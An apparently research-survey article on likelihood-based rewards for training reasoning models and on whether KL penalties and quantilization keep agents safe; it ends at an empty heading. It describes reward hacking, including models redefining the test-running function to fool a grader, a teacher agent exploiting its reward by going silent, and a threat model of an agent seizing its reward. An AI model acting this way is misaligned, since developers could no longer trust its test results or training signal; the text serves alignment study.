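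The main designs differ in how they combine the token probabilities. VeriFree, from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses the probability of the whole answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the token probabilities, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues favour the log-probability of the whole answer. JEPO, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has the model reason about the same question $G$ times, averages the answer's probability over those attempts, and then takes the logarithm.

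Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of a reference answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one attempt at reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another.

| Method | Reward | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | $\pi(a^* \mid q, z)$ | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| RLPR | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^* \rvert}\sum_t \pi(a^*_t \mid q, z, a^*_{<t})$ | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability | $\ln \pi(a^* \mid q, z)$ | −5.07 | −3.46 |
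| JEPO | $\ln \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \pi(a^* \mid q, z_i)$ | −3.97 for the two together | |

When only one string counts as correct, VeriFree has the same objective as an ordinary correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model would give the right answer 30% of the time after some piece of reasoning, the correctness reward is 1 in 30% of samples, while VeriFree's reward is 0.3 every time, so the averages are equal. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's gradient estimates are never noisier than those from a correctness reward.

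### One part reinforcement, one part supervised learning

The model computes its own reward here, so training can raise the reward in two ways. It can change the reasoning, or it can change how the model answers after a given piece of reasoning. The gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_z[R(z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,R(z)\,\nabla \ln \pi(z \mid q) + \nabla R(z)\,\big].$$

The term with $\nabla \ln \pi(z \mid q)$ is reinforcement learning. In practice the algorithm subtracts the average reward for the question from $R(z)$, so reasoning that scores above average becomes more likely. For the log-probability reward, the other term is $\nabla \ln \pi(a^* \mid q, z)$, which is ordinary supervised learning on the reference answer with the model's own reasoning placed before it. For VeriFree, it is the same expression multiplied by $\pi(a^* \mid q, z)$.

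Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose reasoning ends in "a total of 7 apples" when the reference answer is 6. If the model then gives "6" a probability of 1%, VeriFree multiplies the supervised term by 0.01, so the term has almost no effect. The log-probability reward applies the term in full and teaches the model to write "6" after concluding "7". Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages poor reasoning. Tang and colleagues had a related problem with short mathematical answers. A large weight on the supervised term made the model overfit, and they think this was because it was memorising answers regardless of the reasoning. Weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best.

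Leaving out the supervised term also has a drawback, because reinforcement can only strengthen responses that the model already produces. *NOVER* (2025) uses no supervised term and bases the reward on the perplexity of the reference answer. The researchers tested it on questions about conversations. Some of the questions rest on a false premise, such as asking what someone thought of a film when that person had missed the discussion. A 7-billion-parameter model got 14.6% right before training, 23.4% after training with NOVER and 29.7% after ordinary supervised learning. The researchers explain that the model had hardly ever rejected a question, so NOVER had little to reinforce.

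### Why the logarithm matters

Suppose a dataset repeats a question many times, and the reference answer is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. If the model answers A with probability $x$ and B otherwise, the average log-probability reward is $0.7\ln x + 0.3\ln(1-x)$, and the average probability reward is $0.7x + 0.3(1-x)$.

| Probability of A | Average log-probability reward | Average probability reward |
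|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The log-probability reward is highest when the model reproduces the 70/30 split, and the probability reward is highest when it always answers A.

With the weighted coin, a log-probability reward had the opposite effect and made the agent always pick heads. The difference is in who chooses the outcome. The agent chose how the coin landed, and a fixed model scored its choice. Here the data supply the answer, and the score depends on the probability that the agent gave it. If $p$ is the distribution of reference answers, then

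$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[\ln \pi(a)] = -H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data, so the agent can raise its reward only by reducing the forward KL divergence. This divergence is infinite if the agent assigns zero probability to any answer that occurs in the data. A likelihood reward can therefore be mode-covering when the scored text comes from outside the agent.

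This protects the variety of the answers, but not of the reasoning, which the agent still chooses. It also favours reasoning that leaves the question open. Suppose a model's reasoning always settles on one answer, A in 70% of attempts and B in 30%, and the reference answers are split the same way. The model's answers match the data perfectly, but the log-probability reward scores each attempt separately, and an attempt that rules out B gets −∞ whenever the reference answer is B.

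JEPO penalizes commitment to an answer less than the log-probability reward does, because it averages the reference answer's probability over a group of attempts before taking the logarithm. Suppose half of a model's attempts give the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The model gives that answer half the time overall, and $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, but the log-probability reward averages −1.20. JEPO's reward averages −0.95 with two attempts per group and approaches −0.69 as the group grows.

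When answers are long, a model can learn from their log-probability but not from their probability, which is too close to zero. One model that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained started with an average log-probability of −1.29 per token on proofs. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-56}$. Reasoning that made the proof 20,000 times as probable would add about 10 to the log-probability reward, but VeriFree's reward, which is the probability itself, would still be about $10^{-52}$. Zhou and colleagues trained with VeriFree only on answers of fewer than seven tokens.

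RLPR averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which keeps the reward from vanishing without using a logarithm. When Yu and colleagues replaced this average with the likelihood of the whole sequence, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% the model scored before any training. However, averaging can shrink the reward for improving the tokens that matter. If only one token in a ten-token answer is hard to guess, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.9 adds only 0.08 to the reward.

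### Short answers: similar accuracy, different confidence

In February 2026 Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They used two sets of mathematics problems with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), and averaged two runs per setting. They measured accuracy both with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and by sampling from the model's probabilities. The supervised models in the last column answered without reasoning.

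| Model and dataset | Measure | Correctness | VeriFree | Average token probability | Log-probability | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy (%) | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| | Sampled (%) | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 | 10.0 |
| | Perplexity | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy (%) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 18.3 |
| | Sampled (%) | 55.4 | 53.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 12.0 |
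| | Perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy (%) | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 9.9 |
| | Sampled (%) | 28.5 | 28.5 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 5.1 |
| | Perplexity | 16.9 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy (%) | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 11.5 |
| | Sampled (%) | 38.6 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 6.5 |
| | Perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

With greedy decoding, all the rewards did about equally well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood-based variant beat the correctness reward, but the log-probability reward did slightly worse than it for Qwen on DeepScaleR, and the lead over it exceeded two points only for Llama on DeepScaleR.

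As expected from the 70/30 example, the rewards lead to different accuracy when the model samples its answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% is always right under greedy decoding but right only 60% of the time when it samples. The log-probability reward encourages this kind of hedging, so Llama trained with it scores nearly seven points lower on MATH than Llama trained with the correctness reward when sampling, but no lower with greedy decoding.

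Perplexity shows the benefit of hedging. A correctness reward treats a wrong answer the same whether the model was 99% or 100% sure of it, so the model has no reason to leave some probability on the right answer. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, training for correctness raised the perplexity of the reference answers from 13.1 to 34.9. The log-probability reward lowered it to 1.8. This was better than supervised learning, so the reasoning did help the model predict the answers.

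The results also suggest that the hedging happens within each attempt. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the log-probability of the reference answer after one attempt at reasoning and after averaging the answer's probability over 32 attempts. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, averaging raised the log-probability from −2.73 to −1.68 with VeriFree, as we would expect if different attempts committed to different answers, but only from −0.59 to −0.56 with the log-probability reward.

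JEPO fell between the log-probability reward and VeriFree, as expected from its formula. In runs with four attempts per question, Qwen's sampled accuracy on DeepScaleR was 22.3% with the log-probability reward, 27.1% with JEPO and 31.3% with VeriFree, with perplexities of 2.0, 2.6 and 12.1 respectively. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no strong difference between JEPO and plain log-probability under greedy decoding, and consider JEPO's extra complexity unjustified. They also think sampling explains why the log-probability reward looked weak on MATH in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

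### Beyond mathematics

Reference-answer rewards also work in other subjects. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 61,000 questions from many fields. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a second model checked the answers during training. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6% with RLPR, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based correctness reward and 49.4% for VeriFree. They were comparing VeriFree with their own method, and found that VeriFree's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

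In RLPR, Yu and colleagues also try to reward only what the reasoning contributes. An easy answer is probable whatever reasoning the model writes, so they compute a second score, $r'$, for the same answer without any reasoning. The final reward is $r - r'$, with negative values set to zero. Without this correction, accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 52.7%.

Subtracting $r'$ probably doesn't help by itself. The algorithm compares each attempt with others on the same question, and $r'$ is the same for all of them, so it cancels. *NOVER* leaves out a similar step for this reason. Setting negative values to zero does change the comparison. If the answer scores 0.6 without reasoning, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 after three attempts, the rewards become 0.2, 0 and 0. The model no longer gets credit for reasoning that lowers the answer's score just because another attempt lowers it more.

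All these methods give one reward to the whole piece of reasoning. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, start from the log-probability reward, without its supervised term, and divide the credit among the tokens. For each reasoning token, they take its log-probability when the prompt contains the reference answer and subtract its log-probability under the frozen starting model without the answer. Tokens that fit the answer better get more of the credit. They limit the size of this adjustment so that it never turns a penalty into a reward.

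| Reward | Mathematics and science, 7 benchmarks | General reasoning, 4 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Log-probability with credit per token | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The plain log-probability reward helped only on general reasoning, where good answers are more likely to fail a strict match with the reference. All these scores come from greedy decoding, which hides the harm from hedging.

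### On long answers, the reasoning disappears

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained both models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs (NuminaProof) and about 50,000 general instructions (Alpaca), most of which have long answers. They measured the perplexity of the reference answers and the length of the reasoning, which includes about five formatting tokens.

| Model and dataset | Measure | Before training | Log-probability | JEPO | VeriFree | Supervised |
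|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | Perplexity | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.04 |
| | Reasoning (tokens) | 474 | 9 | 34 | 470 | 5 |
| Qwen, proofs | Perplexity | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.78 | 3.27 | 2.77 |
| | Reasoning (tokens) | 226 | 5 | 14 | 225 | 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | Perplexity | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 4.84 | 2.56 |
| | Reasoning (tokens) | 134 | 14 | 15 | 59 | 5 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | Perplexity | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.45 | 3.66 | 2.44 |
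| | Reasoning (tokens) | 84 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 5 |

With the log-probability reward, Llama's reasoning on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9. After that, the models could learn only from the supervised term, so they became almost identical to models trained by supervised learning. VeriFree did not shorten the reasoning on proofs because its reward was too small to have an effect, but it did shorten the reasoning on Alpaca.

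The reasoning seems to shorten because of a correlation that exists before training starts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues generated 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 questions and found that, for a given question, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less probable. Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same question, so it pushes the model towards shorter reasoning. The same correlation existed on MATH, where the reasoning also shortened at first but later recovered its length. Short answers like those in MATH are hard to guess without working them out, so the model can earn more reward by reasoning again.

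They tried three remedies:

- **A stronger KL penalty** towards the starting model preserved the reasoning but made the reference answers less probable.
- **A penalty for short reasoning**, with thresholds from 100 to 500 tokens, had the same effect.
- **A warm start** first taught the model to produce reference answers after its own reasoning. The length then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched supervised learning.

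Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two explanations but consider neither complete. Long reasoning may take longer to learn because it is harder to tell which of its tokens helped. If so, the penalty for short reasoning should have worked. Alternatively, a model that writes a long answer may have enough time to reason internally while writing it, so written reasoning adds little.

The scoring method may also contribute. The model predicts each token of the proof after reading all the correct tokens before it. Those tokens make the proof's plan clearer, so reasoning helps mainly with the opening. Suppose reasoning makes the opening of a 300-token proof 5 nats more predictable, but makes each of the 300 tokens 0.02 nats less predictable because it puts distance between the question and the proof. The total loss is 6 nats, which exceeds the gain, so the model scores higher without reasoning.

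### Does longer training bring the reasoning back?

Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than supervised learning did after the same number of passes through the data, and it was still ahead at the end of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say these runs were about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues say the reasoning for long answers was usually a high-level outline of the proof. The supervised term was essential here, and without it the model stopped improving at a worse level. The best weight for the term was around 1.

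So the collapse on proofs may be temporary and end with longer training, as it did on MATH. But the two studies also used models of different sizes, and nobody has trained the smaller models for longer to check. Tang and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted existing proofs, because they considered it too hard to reliably assess proofs that the models wrote.

A model can write better answers without predicting the references any better. In the *NOVER* experiments, which covered seven datasets including open-ended questions, stories and translation, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% accuracy after NOVER training, compared with 38.9% after supervised learning. A language model judged the open-ended answers. The supervised models had learned to answer directly, so much of NOVER's advantage may come from reasoning before answering, a benefit that does not appear in the perplexity results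 for long answers.

### Can a model exploit a reference-answer reward?

The model doesn't see the reference answer while it reasons, but it can guess it. Once the model has written "so the answer is 6", it gives "6" a probability close to 1, so a lucky guess gets as much reward as a careful derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes this argument about correctness rewards and conjectures that they teach models to guess an answer and then check it instead of deriving it. VeriFree has the same objective when only one answer is correct, so the argument applies to it too. No controlled training experiment has tested the conjecture yet.

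A log-probability reward discourages confident guessing, but the model can take another shortcut by listing the candidates. If it can't tell which of four answers is right, naming all four and giving each a probability of 25% earns a reward of −1.39. Committing to one with 99% confidence earns −4.28 on average. The list accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, but it isn't the reasoning the designers wanted.

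*NOVER* provides the clearest evidence of exploitation. Training failed when it used only the perplexity reward and a reward for correct formatting. Some models wrote overlong, garbled reasoning, while others wrote almost nothing, such as a single keyword naming the subject of the question. Such a keyword could make the answer more likely by priming the model for the answer's vocabulary.

The researchers attribute both failures to the scoring model, a separate copy of the policy that fell out of step as the policy changed. The formula probably contributed to the garbled text. NOVER rewards a low value of

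$$\exp\left(-\frac{\ln \pi(a^* \mid q, z)}{|a^*|\,(1 + \ln |z|)}\right),$$

where $|z|$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens. The researchers divide by $1 + \ln|z|$ to correct for length, but this makes longer reasoning score better even if it adds nothing. If the answer averages −1 nat per token after 10 tokens of reasoning, the value is 1.35. If it averages −2 after 1,000 tokens, the value is 1.29, which counts as better although the answer has become less probable.

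Updating the scoring copy every 100 steps greatly reduced the problem. The researchers also added a reward for reasoning that was both shorter and more helpful than other attempts, and gave no reward to badly formatted responses. With all these changes, training stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps.

Yu and colleagues report that RLPR's reward had almost no correlation with a response's length (−0.06) or entropy (0.06), which rules out an obvious length or entropy bias in ordinary responses. But they measured these correlations on a fixed sample, so the results don't show what a model would find after thousands of training steps toward a higher reward.

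The answer is more likely to leak when information about it enters the training signal in other ways. In GeneralThinker, a token gets more credit if it becomes more probable once the model has seen the answer. This rewards steps that really lead to the answer, but it could also reward remarks that hint at the answer without justifying it. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses a similar signal to detect possible leaks. It trains one model to rewrite questions for another and penalises a rewrite that makes the reference answer much easier to predict, because the rewrite may have given the answer away. VeriFree would reward the same rise in probability.

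### Learning the references' wording

A reference-answer reward also favours the reference's exact wording. If the reference is "8/5", a model that tends to write "1.6" gets a low reward even when its reasoning is correct. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy improved slightly.

When answers are longer, more of what the model learns is probably their wording. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems with more complicated answers, a correctness reward raised accuracy but did not make the reference answers more probable, whereas JEPO did both. A correctness reward is the same for every equivalent form of an answer, so it does not train the model to favor the form in the dataset. On proofs, every method's predictions improved sharply at the start of training, which Tang and colleagues attribute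 to the models learning the format.

The model also learns the references' mistakes. If 5% of the references for a kind of question contain the same error, the best policy under a log-probability reward gives that wrong answer 5% of the time. Greedy decoding would remove this error, but not one that most of the references share.

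## Does staying likely under a trusted model keep an agent safe?

Staying likely under a trusted model protects against a harm only if the model gives that harm almost no probability and the agent must stay close to the model. Here the agent pursues a separate reward, and likelihood constrains it through a KL penalty for departing from a model of people its designers trust. In principle, this works well if the penalty compares the agent with those people. In practice, it compares the agent with an imitation of them, which gives some probability to things they would never do, and training can lead the agent to do those things.

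### What a KL limit rules out

If the trusted model gives an action zero probability, then even a one-in-a-billion chance of the agent taking it makes the KL divergence from the agent to the model infinite. An agent held to any finite limit on that divergence therefore never takes the action.

Other measures of distance lack this property. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With a limit of 0.01 on this distance, an agent could take a forbidden action 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more probable, even if the trusted model is perfect.

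They also write that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the trusted model. How unlikely depends on the limit. If an outcome has probability $p$ under the trusted model and $q$ under the agent, a limit of $b$ nats guarantees only that

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le b.$$

Making a one-in-a-million disaster certain requires a KL divergence of $\ln 10^6 = 13.8$ nats from the trusted model. An agent limited to 1 nat could still raise the disaster's probability to 9.5% if it used all of it to do so. So the limit protects much less against rare harms than against harms that have zero probability under the trusted model.

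### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related method with a stronger guarantee. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

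A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as probable as it was in the original distribution. If some actions do harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the agent imitated the person. For a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Taylor shows that quantilization is the best strategy that limits expected harm in this way.

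A quantilizer's KL divergence from the original distribution is $\ln(1/q)$, so we can compare it with an agent that has only a KL limit. The table shows how probable each could make the one-in-a-million disaster.

| KL divergence (nats) | Worst case with only a KL limit | Quantilizer with the same divergence | Its worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | Picks from the top 90% | 1.1 in a million |
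| 1 | 9.5% | Picks from the top 37% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | Picks from the top 0.0045% | 2.2% |

The KL limit allows so much more because it applies to an average. An agent can behave normally most of the time and concentrate all of its permitted divergence on one outcome.

A KL penalty with a fixed weight $\beta$ gives a guarantee more like the quantilizer's if the reward is bounded. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{R/\beta}$, so if the reward lies between 0 and 1, no outcome becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as under the trusted model. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. With the weight of 0.001 mentioned earlier, it is $e^{1000}$, which is too large to protect against anything possible under the trusted model.

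Quantilization depends on a good starting distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues for trusting a human one because teachers may forget to include some failures in the reward, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten decisions in a row and picks from the top 10% each time, a sequence of actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the starting distribution.

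### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Both methods depend on what the trusted person would do, but designers usually have only a model fitted to that person's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show how this can go wrong. Suppose the trusted person always plays tails, but the model imitating them gives heads a probability of 0.5%, and so does the agent.

| From | To | KL divergence (nats) |
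|---|---|---|
| Person | Imitation | 0.005 |
| Agent | Imitation | 0 |
| Agent | Person | ∞ |

The model is an excellent imitation of the person by the usual standard, but an agent that matches it exactly still sometimes plays heads, which the person never does. Training a predictive model reduces the divergence from the person to the model, and this divergence barely rises when the model gives heads a little extra probability. The constraint on the agent limits the divergence from the agent to the model. With a limit of 5.3 nats, the agent could play heads every time.

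### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

One might hope that a better imitation would remove the extra probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that in new situations even an ideal one would keep it. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, where length is in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average

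$$\xi(a \mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(a \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $\nu$ is one program's model of the person, and $w(\nu \mid h)$ is its weight after the data.

Suppose we have ten years of recordings of a driver in a city where it never snows. One program predicts that the driver stops at red lights. Another predicts the same until the first snowfall, then predicts reckless speeding. The recordings are equally probable under both programs, so no amount of snowless data changes the ratio of their weights. The second program starts with less weight because it is longer, but the difference depends only on the length of the extra instruction.

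The proof of their Theorem 1 generalises this:

1. Take an event $E$ that has never happened, and a policy $\pi^*$ that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. For every program $\nu$, write a program $\nu'$ that copies $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then follows $\pi^*$. This adds at most $\Delta$ bits.
3. Before $E$, $\nu$ and $\nu'$ make identical predictions, so $\nu'$ always has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$.
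4. Adding up all the programs, the imitator gives every sequence of actions after $E$ at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it.

The KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the imitator is therefore at most $\Delta$ bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats), where

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d.$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object, $U$ is the utility function, $v$ is the value the policy must exceed, and $d$ is a small constant. If $\Delta$ is 50 bits, for example, then once $E$ has happened, an agent with a limit of 35 nats can do almost anything that earns reward. The agent can imitate the base model until $E$ happens without using up any of the limit.

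The result holds no matter how safe the person is. More training data helps only by covering more simple events, so that the events still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

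The third term is the hardest to interpret because it includes the probability of the entire history, but the program needs only an approximation of that probability. If the probability is $2^{-10^{12}}$, specifying it precisely enough to get within 1% of the best value takes roughly 60 bits, or 42 nats. That is a lot for one conversation but little for an agent's lifetime, since an agent that used 0.01 nats per action would reach 42 nats in about 4,000 actions.

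The theorem shows that a policy with nearly the highest reward fits within the limit. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that such a policy would be dangerous, citing earlier work on imperfect utility functions and power-seeking in support. They consider it fairly plausible that an advanced agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and real models can fail in the opposite way, as the fitted policies did by being most certain where they had no data.

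### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The student was played by Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without further training for chat. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy that the teacher was kept close to. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

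The researchers first tried the usual per-token KL penalty but could not find a weight that worked. With a low weight, the agent ignored the penalty once it had found a high-reward strategy, and with a high weight, it never started learning. They then built a policy whose total KL over an episode could not exceed a set budget, and gradually raised that budget to 10 or 20 nats during training.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were empty too. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, but empty exchanges are so short that many fit into an episode. For example, if a friendly exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, six would fit and earn 5.4 in total, while 32 empty exchanges of eight tokens would fit and earn 16. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty exchanges. With 10 nats, it could not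 force silence every time, but it spent nearly all its budget trying.

GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

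Cohen and colleagues also trained agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halves the budget per token. The teacher's empty responses were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Most of the KL divergence comes from the first few empty turns, because after those the base model also assigns high probability to empty responses. A longer episode can therefore include more of them with almost no increase in the total. They recommend that developers monitor the total KL divergence, because the average per token can be misleadingly low.

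The silence may be an error in the imitation, as the theory suggests. Behaviour that uses up 10 nats can be as rare as 1 in 22,000 under the base model ($e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from the model of them. But this is a guess, because nobody counted such conversations in the data. Real transcripts with several blank turns may well continue with more blank turns, so even with a perfect model, the agent could have stayed silent while using few further nats.

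The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not test one step of the theory. In the theory, a dangerous policy is simple because "get the most reward" is a short instruction, but silence is simple for a different reason. They also say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. They did observe an agent steering an imitative model into simple behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small. The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025, but the experiment used Mixtral, which is now an old model, and no source reports a repeat on a current one.

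### When the reward makes very large errors

Keeping an agent close to a trusted model can also fail when the model is perfect, if the reward sometimes contains enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted model.

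An agent can raise its average reward by occasionally producing outcomes with huge errors. To add about 10, it can produce errors above 100 in 10% of runs, above 1,000 in 1%, or above a million in one run in 100,000. The table shows the penalty for each option if the chance of an error above $t$ under the trusted model is $t^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

| Errors the agent seeks | How often | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
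|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the agent can exploit larger errors while departing less from the trusted model. "Catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the agent does no better than the trusted model by the true standard, despite its enormous reward, not that it causes a disaster.

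A KL penalty works if the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of true utility. As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy's true utility rises without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear ones. They also searched for text with an exceptionally high reward under one of the models. Producing their highest-reward text 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

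This is some reassurance about the models they tested, though they could not search all possible text. Their theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist, and they think training would more likely end with both high reward and high divergence. A reward with an upper limit prevents the problem, so it doesn't arise when a model earns 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. But clipping the reward can do harm. In their example, a trading agent whose reward could not go below a certain level would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

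The assumption that errors are independent of quality is more doubtful than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Earlier experiments with reward models found that true quality falls when optimisation goes too far, which shouldn't happen if both assumptions hold. Kwa and colleagues suspect that text whose reward is much too high tends to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked so far.

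### Do KL penalties prevent reward hacking in current models?

Recent work treats the KL penalty as the standard defence but looks for something better. The clearest new test is in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which trained a language model on coding tasks. The model could fool the grader by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests. Without regularisation, and with a system prompt matching the one from training, 49.8% of responses did this while giving a wrong solution. A stronger KL penalty on the policy suppressed the cheating, but it also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within three percentage points of the untrained model's under every prompt.

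We should expect this trade-off because the penalty depends only on how improbable a solution is. A clever new solution and a clever new exploit receive the same penalty if the original model would write them equally often.

A more basic complaint, made in a reply to the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, is that the penalty may act mostly on sentences. It keeps the text natural, but the model can still write long, fluent paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. The chain rule makes this plausible, since each step adds little to the penalty if it follows naturally from the text before it. The post itself argues, more optimistically, that training methods that limit changes in behaviour make bizarre strategies less likely, unless the model has already succeeded with something similar. However, it adds that the limit should ideally apply to changes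 in outcomes rather than actions.

Several proposals keep the idea of a leash but attach it to something else:

- **The size of internal changes.** *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the token-level penalty with a constraint on the reward model's internal representation of responses. The aim is to leave the policy more freedom.
- **The direction of learning.** Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that training runs with reward hacking changed direction much more than clean runs. Restricting updates to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking on mathematics problems, though a delay is less than prevention.
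- **The reward.** *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. No response becomes more than N times as probable, much as with a quantilizer, but quality can still fall as N grows. The paper lowers the reward of atypical responses instead of limiting how far the selection may move.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality can rise and then fall as selection by methods like best-of-N gets stronger. It also proposes ways to stop near the peak.

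### An imitator that asks for help

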